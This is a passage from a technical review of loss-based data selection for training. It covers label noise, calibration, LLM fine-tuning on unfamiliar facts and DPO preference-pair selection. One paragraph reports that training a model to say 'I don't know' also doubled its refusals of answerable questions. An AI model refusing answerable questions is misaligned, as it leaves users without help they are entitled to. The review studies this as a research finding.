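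In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors that a network learns early are more harmful than those it learns later. They gave 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, with errors that depended on each image's appearance. They then trained a network and split the mislabelled images into five groups of 4,000, ordered by when the network first predicted the wrong label in two consecutive epochs. They trained new networks from scratch on each group combined with the 30,000 correctly labelled images. All five training sets had about 12 per cent wrong labels, but the one with the earliest-learned errors produced clearly the lowest test accuracy.

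Yuan and colleagues also estimated how much each training example raised the loss on clean held-out images. The average score was 4.96 for the 4,000 errors learned earliest and 3.01 for the last 4,000, while easy, correctly labelled examples scored −2.22, meaning that they lowered the loss. The early errors tend to look like the wrong class they are labelled as. One image labelled "ship" shows an aeroplane against the sea. In the network's internal features, 54 per cent of the early-learned errors were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of the true class, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

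Prioritising high loss could still be harmful despite these results. The late-learned errors did harm even at equal weight, and the estimated harm grows roughly in proportion to the weight. On that estimate, giving a late-learned error about 1.65 times the weight would make it as damaging as an early-learned one.

Early Cutting looks for wrong labels among the examples that a network learned early, using a later version of the same network from the point where it begins to overfit. It removes an example if three conditions hold: its loss is in the top 10 per cent, the later network's confidence in the label it predicts instead is in the top 20 per cent, and the loss is among the 20 per cent least sensitive to small changes in the image. A rule that prioritised high loss at that stage would give these examples more weight.

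On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent appearance-dependent errors, the full method reached 90.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.8 for ordinary training and 81.9 for Co-teaching. On CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, it reached 66.5 per cent, compared with 54.5 for ordinary training. The filter accounts for only a small part of these gains, since the full method also repeats the selection three times and trains two networks that learn from each other. In a simpler test on CIFAR-10 with the same appearance-dependent errors, adding the filter to selection by learning time raised accuracy from 83.1 to 84.3 per cent. The filter removed 300 more examples, 91 per cent of them mislabelled. When the errors were random, it removed 98 more, only 56 per cent of them mislabelled, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

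### How wrong labels change confidence

Wrong labels can make a model underconfident or overconfident, depending on whether it has memorised them. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, give a simple example of underconfidence. If 30 per cent of the training labels for some kind of input are wrong, a model that learns the proportions will give the right answer a probability of 0.7. On test data with correct labels, it will be right every time, but its confidence will be only 0.7.

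They tested this on CIFAR-100 by replacing 30 per cent of the labels in 50 of the 100 classes with random ones and leaving the rest clean. On test images from the noisy classes, accuracy was 0.689 and mean confidence was 0.627, so the network was underconfident. On the clean classes, accuracy was 0.768 and mean confidence was 0.781, so it was slightly overconfident.

One temperature for the whole model cannot correct errors in opposite directions. In this experiment it reduced ECE only from 3.8 to 3.6 per cent, while a separate temperature for each predicted class reduced it to 3.2. For the worst class, ECE fell from 37 per cent to 33 with a single temperature and to 24 with separate ones. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, overall ECE was 6.5 per cent without correction, 3.7 with one temperature and 1.2 with ten.

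Zhao and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to stopping training before the network has fitted the wrong labels. With 30 per cent label noise throughout CIFAR-100, accuracy on held-out data peaked at epoch 61, compared with epoch 172 on clean data. If training continues until the network fits every label, it becomes overconfident instead. Zhang and colleagues' network, which memorised random labels and classified a tenth of the test images correctly, would have an ECE approaching 0.9.

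Prioritising high loss should strengthen whichever effect is present. In a single pass over plentiful data with two possible answers, sampling in proportion to 1 − p would lower the 0.7 probability to 0.60. Over many passes, it would make the confident errors appear sooner.

### Calibrating the model that looks for errors

Calibration can also help to find wrong labels. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, using 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by simple rules, such as calling a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant". Between 3 and 50 per cent of the labels were wrong. They ranked the examples with four existing detectors, removed the least trusted examples, trained a classifier on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data. They then repeated this after calibrating the detectors' models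 with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence score with the accuracy observed at about that score and keeps the scores in the same order. The table shows on how many datasets calibration improved or worsened the final classifier.

| Detector | Evidence for trusting a label | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Loss | Low loss after training | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| AUM | Large lead over the best rival label during training | 15 | 3 | 1 |
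| CleanLab | High probability from models that did not train on the example | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Consensus | Agreement among models that did not train on the example | 13 | 3 | 3 |

The improvement was statistically significant for every detector. On Amazon reviews, where a quarter of the labels were wrong, test loss was 0.63 with no filtering. Filtering by loss reduced it to 0.58 without calibration and 0.36 with calibration. Removing every wrong label would have given 0.33. On some other datasets, calibration made no difference.

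The benefit depends on having some correct labels. When the calibration data contained the same kinds of errors as the training data, calibration made results worse about as often as it improved them. A few dozen clean examples were enough to help, and the gains levelled off in the hundreds, so checking a few hundred labels by hand may be enough. All the models were linear classifiers, so the result may not hold for large networks.

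Chibane and colleagues suggest temperature scaling for deep networks, but with two classes, a single temperature never changes which examples have the highest loss. Platt scaling, which they also tested successfully, can change which ones do because it adds a constant that raises the scores of one class and lowers those of the other.

### A screening procedure

Nobody appears to have tested the following steps as a whole, but each follows from the evidence above.

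1. Check the labels of about 200 random examples by hand, and of another 200 from those the priority rule would favour. If 5 per cent of the random sample is wrong, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A much higher rate in the favoured sample shows that the rule is concentrating errors.
2. Split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others, stopping when accuracy on held-out data peaks. A model that has memorised a wrong label will give it a low loss.
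3. Calibrate the scoring models on the hand-checked random sample, using a method that can treat classes differently.
4. Sort the high-loss examples by entropy. If the model is confident in a different answer, the label may be wrong. If it spreads its probability over several answers, the example may be ambiguous.
5. Look for errors with a low loss as well, by comparing early and late versions of the model and by checking pairs of classes that annotators often confuse.
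6. Ask people to relabel the suspects without showing them the recorded label. Correct the clear mistakes, and where people disagree, keep the range of answers so that the model can learn the uncertainty.
7. Repeat the check of the favoured examples before turning on the priority rule, and count the removals and corrections in each class.

### Rare but correct examples

The most serious failure of this kind of screening is that it can discard rare but correctly labelled examples. A model that has seen few examples of a kind gives their labels a low probability, just as it does with wrong labels. Chibane and colleagues show this with a set of text messages, about 10 per cent of which were spam. The five messages that an uncalibrated detector rated least reliable were all labelled "spam", three of them correctly. After calibration, three of the five lowest-rated messages had wrong labels, including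 two spam messages labelled as legitimate.

Measuring memorisation directly doesn't reliably separate wrong labels from correct but unusual examples. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a standard definition of memorisation as the probability that a model predicts an example's label after training with that example, minus the probability after training without it. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8. Both a mislabelled example and a correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed of dog can have that score. Their survey also cites evidence that memorising rare, atypical examples improves accuracy on similar ones. Yuan and colleagues warn that Early Cutting could remove valid examples of minority classes when classes are very uneven in size or many labels are wrong.

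Losing these examples also harms calibration. When Zhao and colleagues cut half of the CIFAR-100 classes to a tenth of their usual size, those classes had an accuracy of 0.396 and mean confidence of 0.728. The full-size classes had an accuracy of 0.841 and mean confidence of 0.909. Mean confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by 0.33 on the small classes and 0.07 on the others.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage to a rare class. If a class makes up 1 per cent of the test data and its accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.4, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy, confidence and the number of examples removed therefore need checking for each class. If nobody can verify a suspect label, training can keep the example at its ordinary weight. This avoids amplifying a possible error while still letting the model learn from what may be a rare example.

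## Fine-tuning a language model on material it finds hard

A correct, clearly worded label can still have a high loss if it states a fact that the language model never learned. This often happens in fine-tuning, when a model that has already learned from a huge body of text trains further on a few thousand questions and answers or example conversations. Research on such examples seems to conflict. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that as a model learns unknown facts, it gives more wrong answers about facts it knew before. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that unknown material improves calibration and that familiar material causes overconfidence. A rule that prioritises high loss will favour unknown facts, so it matters which result applies.

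### Finding out what a model knows

Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts by testing PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, on questions about them. They asked each question with ten different prompts and recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, which made 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and divided the known facts into three grades by how reliably the model produced them.

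Testing by loss takes much less compute, since it needs only one pass through the model. Wang and colleagues used a loss threshold to separate known from unknown examples during training. It agreed with the answer-based test about 99 per cent of the time on five multiple-choice datasets and 84 per cent of the time on two with free-form answers. The higher figure is less impressive because the loss on a multiple-choice question can determine whether the labelled answer is the model's first choice. With four options, a loss below 0.69 means the labelled answer has more than half the probability and must be the first choice, while a loss above 1.39 means it cannot be. In free text, a familiar fact can also have a high loss if the wording is unfamiliar.

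### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

In their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after five to ten epochs, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything, and it did worse on the held-out questions the more unknown facts the training set contained.

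A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set, and accuracy is in per cent. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured drop between the best stopping point and epoch 50 was also 4.2 points, from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set, though by less.

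The next table shows what happened when every training example came from one category. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers only test facts that the original model always got right.

| Training facts | Original model's answers | Accuracy, early stopping | Accuracy, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
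| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The best training facts were those the model knew unreliably. A rule that ranks examples by raw loss would tend to pass over them in favour of the unknown and weakly known facts, which did the most damage. (A rule based on reducible loss would not necessarily avoid this, because a reference model that happens to know a fact will mark it as learnable.)

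Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but later studies reproduced the effect in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts they had known before training. The smallest model's accuracy on these facts reached 93 per cent within two epochs, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Its accuracy stayed stable when it was trained only on known facts.

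The harm from unfamiliar material depends on how it is spread across kinds of question, as well as on its overall share of the dataset. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first taught a model about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the training questions about one attribute concerned people the model had not been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had been taught about. The damage grew slowly if some questions about familiar people remained for that attribute, and quickly if none did. A small amount of unfamiliar material can therefore do disproportionate harm when it makes up all the examples of one kind.

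### Why the old facts disappear

One explanation for these errors is that the model may learn to guess if training rewards an answer to every question, including those it cannot answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested this against the idea that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds perfectly, so a habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy on real places by a similar amount in both cases. Accuracy fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 with identifiers.

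In smaller sets of 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new and real places, from 2.1 points for identifiers to 10.3 for realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory in which each update for one name also shifts the answers for similar names. The model predicts more forgetting at higher learning rates, and less for facts whose right answer had a large lead over its rivals. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters.)

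Dang and colleagues give a different but compatible explanation. In their models, learning unknown facts weakened attention to the person's name, so the answer depended more on the surrounding words. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. All their invented people had realistic names, so their experiment could not show the difference Kaplan and colleagues found between names and identifiers.

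Both teams found ways to reduce the damage. Dang and colleagues moved known examples to the end of training. When these made up 20 per cent of the data, accuracy approached that of a model trained only on known facts. Even when they made up 5 per cent, putting them at the end worked much better than mixing them in throughout. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new ones. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between words, also works if new facts are not needed. A model trained this way learned the question format but only 1 per cent of the new facts, and still answered 93 per cent of the old ones.

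### Teaching a model to say that it does not know

Unknown examples do less harm if their answers are replaced with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the examples were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Without the new labels, it answered every question and got 43.0 per cent right. Relabelling therefore cut wrong answers from 57 to 22 per cent of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43 to 36 per cent. Accuracy on the answered questions was the same after 50 epochs as at the best stopping point, so relabelling also seems to have prevented the decline in accuracy late in training.

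*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) proposes that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those were confident statements of fact, the model produces another one, and if they were refusals, it refuses. Prioritising high-loss examples could therefore make a model either more honest or less honest, depending on how those examples are labelled.

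Conversations are harder to relabel because one reply may mix known and unknown claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each reply in a training set into separate claims. For each claim that depended on knowledge, they asked the untuned Qwen3-4B model five questions and sampled two answers to each. They kept the claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. Another model then rewrote the reply without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained. In their comparison, filtering claims with this recall test led to more accurate replies than filtering them by token probability.

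To isolate the effect of unknown claims, they trained three versions with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, changing only the share of known claims in the other replies. The table shows each version's results when writing biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
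| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The refusals in training had little effect unless the other replies stayed within what the model knew. A likely reason is that a model can learn to connect refusing with not knowing only if it doesn't also see confident answers to things it doesn't know. (The training replies also contained fewer claims as the known share fell, which the experiment did not control.)

This kind of training can also make a model refuse too much. On a test that replaces nouns in ordinary questions with invented ones, the fully rewritten dataset raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 51 to 79 per cent. But the published precision and recall imply that refusals of answerable questions also rose, from 24 to 47 per cent. Giving refusals extra weight would probably make this worse. If 30 per cent of a certain kind of question should be refused, counting each refusal three times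 raises the refusal rate that minimises the training loss to 56 per cent. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain, by rewarding abstention.

### Why familiar examples can cause overconfidence

Wang and colleagues measured confidence directly, using the probability the model gave its answer. They divided questions from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, into known and unknown. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six training sets of equal size, with unknown-to-known ratios of 5:0, 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 and 0:5. Calibration error rose as the known share increased, both on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets. Even the step from 5:0 to 4:1 raised it. Accuracy did not follow this pattern. The calibration trend also held for three other models and for free-form medical questions.

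They attribute this to the speed of learning. With known examples, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown examples accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, the model trained on known examples had an average confidence above 85 per cent on both right and wrong answers. The confidence of the model trained on unknown examples better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the model trained on known examples.

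How the examples were selected probably contributed too. Training a model only on questions it already gets right makes it overconfident on new ones, whereas training only on questions it gets wrong lowers its confidence. Training on a random sample of OpenBookQA, which avoids such selection, gave a calibration error between the two. Keeping only low-loss examples also makes a model overconfident when labels vary.

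Deleting known examples might therefore seem to be a cure, but the results were mixed. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, and worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead kept all the examples and treated known ones differently. Their method, CogCalib, works as follows:

1. Train briefly with cross-entropy so that the model learns the format of the answers.
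2. Test the model on a small set of training examples and find the loss threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Update the threshold regularly, for example after each epoch.
3. If an example's loss is at or below the threshold, add a penalty on confidence, such as label smoothing.
4. If its loss is above the threshold, use cross-entropy alone.

With label smoothing as the penalty, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 11.2 to 2.5 per cent and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8 to 85.6 per cent. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, ECE fell from 9.5 to 2.0 per cent. Applying the penalty to every example, or to a random selection, reduced accuracy, apparently because it interfered with learning the unknown ones. Temperature scaling reduced ECE on OpenBookQA only to 9.9 per cent. That is a surprisingly small gain given that the temperature was fitted on the same kind of question,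 so the comparison may overstate CogCalib's advantage.

CogCalib penalises confidence on easy examples, whereas Cui and colleagues' difficulty-based penalty applies to hard ones. Their penalty was designed to stop image networks from memorising ambiguous images. A language model that already knows an answer, however, gains little from more training on it except extra confidence.

Ordinary instruction tuning often has a similar effect. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that it raised confidence far more than accuracy, even in languages absent from the tuning data. One Gemma model's average accuracy over 42 languages rose from 33 to 37 per cent, while its ECE rose from 5 to 32 per cent. There were exceptions, such as Mistral-7B, whose ECE on a harder test in 29 languages fell slightly after tuning.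 *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions when asked directly for their confidence. Neither study separated known from unknown training examples, so neither shows which kind caused the problem.

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration when outcomes are uncertain. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to predict which content Luxembourgish users would "like" next. Its ECE after tuning was only 0.6 per cent, although its confidence averaged 78 per cent on right predictions and 66 per cent on wrong ones. People's choices vary even in similar situations, so near-certainty on every example would have increased the training loss unless the model had memorised the examples.

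### Taking smaller steps when the loss is high

Some fine-tuning methods give high-loss material less weight to protect the model's existing abilities, the reverse of the priority rules discussed so far. FLOW gives more weight to sequences that the original model finds easy. DFT multiplies each token's gradient by the token's probability p, and TALR multiplies each token's loss by a power of p. STM ignores tokens whose loss exceeds a threshold. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, object that the hard tokens are often the new names, facts or words that the model is supposed to learn. Their method, FINCH, keeps every token and changes the learning rate.

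It rests on a limit on how much one update can raise the loss on old tasks. To a first approximation, an update changes the log-probability of an old answer by no more than a constant times the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient in turn depends on the gap between the predicted and target probabilities, and a standard inequality limits that gap to the square root of twice the loss. Together these give

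forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

where η is the learning rate, L is the average loss on the batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For small learning rates the first term dominates. This is only an upper limit, and it becomes loose for very unlikely tokens, because √L keeps growing while the gap between two sets of probabilities cannot. It therefore suggests that high-loss batches are risky without proving that they cause more forgetting.

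FINCH keeps the first term roughly constant by setting the learning rate to

η = η_base / √(running average of the loss)

up to a fixed maximum. When the average loss is 4, the learning rate is half what it would be at 1, and when it is 0.25, the rate is double. The running average gives the latest batch a weight of only 10 per cent. If the loss jumps from a steady 1 to 4 for one batch, the average rises to 1.3 and the rate falls by 12 per cent. FINCH thus acts mainly on whole phases of training, especially the early one when most of the material is new, and barely reacts to one odd batch.

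Prashant and colleagues tested it by teaching Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows accuracy on the new facts and the change from the original model on other tests. "General tests" is the average of four tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. The Brier score is calculated from the confidence, between 0 and 100, that the model states on TruthfulQA. All changes are in points. The Brier score is multiplied by 100, and an increase is worse.

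| Method | New facts (%) | General tests | TruthfulQA | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 | −11.7 | +12.8 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | −5.4 | +12.7 |
| DFT | 55.8 | −1.1 | −4.9 | +6.7 |
| STM | 53.8 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

STM and DFT preserved the model's abilities largely because the model learned almost nothing from them. At the threshold used here, STM skipped every token with a probability below 0.08, which would exclude much of the new material. With FLOW, the model learned more but forgot nearly as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. With FINCH, it learned as much as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot far less. A small fixed learning rate did not match FINCH's results. The model scored only 65.8 per cent on the new facts and lost 1.5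 points on the general tests. Limiting the size of the gradients also reduced forgetting, but the model learned much less.

DFT also risks making the model's token probabilities overconfident, which the table doesn't cover. Multiplying the gradient of −ln p by p gives the gradient of −p, so training maximises the average probability of the label. That average is highest when the model is certain of the likeliest answer, even if that answer is right only 80 per cent of the time. Prashant and colleagues would not have detected this change because they measured stated confidence.

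FINCH's smaller rise in the Brier score is weaker evidence of better calibration than it seems, because the score also worsens when accuracy falls. If a model's stated confidence is 90 per cent for every answer, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The 13.9-point fall in accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning would then account for 11.1 points of the 14.7-point rise in its Brier score, even if the stated confidence never changed. FINCH's 2.6-point fall in accuracy would account for only 2.1 points of its 9.1-point rise. On these assumptions, stated confidence accounts for the other 7.0 points under FINCH, compared with 3.6 under ordinary fine-tuning. The figure for FINCH is also larger at any other constant confidence above about 75 per cent.

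This calculation assumes that accuracy fell equally in the confidence test, which used a different prompt, but results from another task support the same conclusion. When the model trained on chemistry questions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 5.9 points and raised the Brier score by 1.4. FINCH raised accuracy by 0.2 points, but it also raised the Brier score by 2.6. FINCH clearly protects what the model knows, but there is little evidence that it keeps the model's stated confidence honest. Measuring mean confidence, ECE and AUROC on the same answers would help settle the question.

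### How far the findings conflict

The studies measured different things, so their results can all be true:

| Study | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Right and wrong short answers | Learning unknown facts causes errors about known ones |
| Wang and colleagues | Probability of the chosen answer, compared with accuracy | Known examples cause overconfidence |
| Prashant and colleagues | Confidence stated as a number, and truthfulness | Smaller steps at high loss preserve truthfulness, with mixed effects on the Brier score |

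A model can become better calibrated while making more errors. Suppose one version of a model is right 80 per cent of the time with a mean confidence of 0.95, and another is right 70 per cent of the time with a mean confidence of 0.72. The second makes 50 per cent more errors, but its overconfidence is only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the first. A user who needs correct answers would prefer the first version, perhaps after temperature scaling.

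Timing explains part of the difference too. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did little harm until the model had memorised them, while Wang and colleagues saw the benefit to calibration when the model was still learning. The theory for networks that fit every label predicts that this benefit would shrink or reverse if training continued until the model had memorised every unknown answer. That prediction is untested, because none of these studies tracked factual errors, answer probabilities and stated confidence together over a long run. The studies also do not support prioritising unknown facts to improve calibration, since any gain may come with a loss of what the model already knows.

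### Choosing the data, the step size and the stopping point

The choice of data depends on whether fine-tuning has to teach new facts. If it only has to teach a format or style of reply, the engineer can remove claims the model doesn't know or replace them with admissions of ignorance, and keep facts the model recalls only some of the time. If it has to teach new facts, the data should also include known examples for each kind of question, with some saved for the end of training. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents when it answers, or further pretraining better suited to adding knowledge. The engineer should check calibration on a random sample of the questions the model will face, because a sample filtered by what the model knows would make its confidence look too low or too high.

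Step size matters most when the new material resembles what the model already knows. Training only the attention layers is a reasonable choice when the model doesn't need to learn new facts. Otherwise, FINCH is simpler than self-distillation because it needs only the training loss. Self-distillation also needs an earlier copy of the model and, in the version Kaplan and colleagues tested, a set of known facts. Prashant and colleagues did not compare the two methods. CogCalib addresses overconfidence on familiar examples, so it could in principle be combined with either method, but the combination would need testing.

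To decide when to stop training, it helps to track accuracy on the new task, accuracy on questions the model answered correctly before tuning, and mean confidence on both. If accuracy on the new task has levelled off and confidence is still rising, further training is mostly making the model more overconfident. If accuracy on the old questions starts to fall before the model has learned all the new facts, stopping protects the old knowledge. Continuing makes sense only if the remaining facts are worth the forgetting, or if a method such as self-distillation keeps the forgetting small.

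## Choosing difficult preference pairs

After fine-tuning on example replies, many language models go through preference training. A person or another model compares two responses to a prompt and marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. Difficulty here is a property of the pair. Researchers disagree about whether the pairs that a model ranks wrongly are the most useful or the most harmful to train on.

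### The hard-example weight inside DPO

Most preference training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference in quality between two responses into the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. If the preferred response has reward r_w and the rejected one r_l, that probability is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to the comparisons. It then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards while staying close to its starting version, called the reference model.

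Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Under the RLHF objective, the best language model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled, where β sets the cost of moving away from the reference. Solving this for the reward gives β times the log of the model's probability divided by the reference probability, plus a term that is the same for both responses and cancels. The language model's own probabilities therefore define an implicit reward. The margin between the two responses is

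m = β · [ln(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))]

where π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference, and y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises −ln σ(m), which is cross-entropy for the question of which response the annotator preferred.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it scales both pushes by β · σ(−m). Since σ(−m) is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong order, DPO already favours hard examples, just as ordinary cross-entropy does. Here are two invented pairs with β = 0.1:

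| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred response, reference → now | −120 → −110 | −90 → −100 |
| Log-probability of rejected response, reference → now | −80 → −100 | −105 → −95 |
| Margin m | 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 3 | 0.1 × (−10 − 10) = −2 |
| Probability of the right order | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Loss | 0.05 | 2.13 |
| Weight σ(−m) | 0.05 | 0.88 |

Pair B gets about 19 times the weight of pair A. "Ranked correctly" refers to the change from the reference model, so pair A qualifies even though the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

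When training begins, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. How strongly training later favours hard pairs depends on β. With β = 0.01, a common setting, the same changes in probability would give weights of 0.43 and 0.55. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight altogether could make the model's output degenerate, probably because training keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses long after the model has learned the pair.

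### Evidence for leaving difficult pairs out

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. To measure difficulty, they split the dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. The result closely matched a measure that takes more compute, the training step after which a model reliably ranks an unseen pair correctly.

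They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. Models trained on only the easier pairs did better than models trained on all the pairs in random order. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the gain came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs that AI models rated. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate rose from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 24.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The unadjusted rates rose more, partly because Selective DPO favours longer answers.

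Larger models could handle harder pairs. On the smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep was 64 per cent for a model of 3 billion parameters and 81 per cent for one of 14 billion.

Wrong labels could also explain some of the harm, but they were probably not the main cause. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40 per cent of pairs, and performance still dropped. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but a sizeable minority could still have been, because reversing every label also spoils the right ones. Better evidence is that correcting only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's ranking raised Mistral-7B's win rate by just 0.3 points.

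In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) controlled for another possible explanation, the size of the training set. They trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in the gap between the two responses' ratings. With DPO, results worsened as the gap narrowed, but the close pairs became useful when the model trained on the preferred response alone with ordinary cross-entropy. DPO rewards only raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, so its loss can fall even as both responses become less likely. This often happens when the responses are similar.

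### Evidence for choosing them

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They used a preference-trained Llama 3 model to compute each pair's implicit reward gap (the margin m). They then trained a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table gives its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

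| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random pairs (10%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The advantage over random pairs is only about one point, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the selected pairs. These had higher overall accuracy than reward models trained on random pairs for all four datasets, but did worse on the reasoning questions for three of them. With SHP, overall accuracy fell from 71 per cent when they kept the hardest tenth of pairs to 63 per cent when they kept the hardest twentieth. The hardest pairs may be bad training data. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop, because a twentieth of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs.

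### Undecided pairs and wrongly ranked pairs

Qi and colleagues' method selects the pairs with the smallest gaps by signed value, so a gap of −5 comes before a gap of 0. It therefore selects the pairs in which the scoring model most strongly favours the rejected response. These pairs also have the highest loss, because the DPO loss falls steadily as the gap rises. The paper's theory, however, assumes that gaps are zero or positive, so that the smallest gaps belong to pairs whose two responses the model scores about equally. Gao and colleagues use essentially the same formula to decide which pairs to discard.

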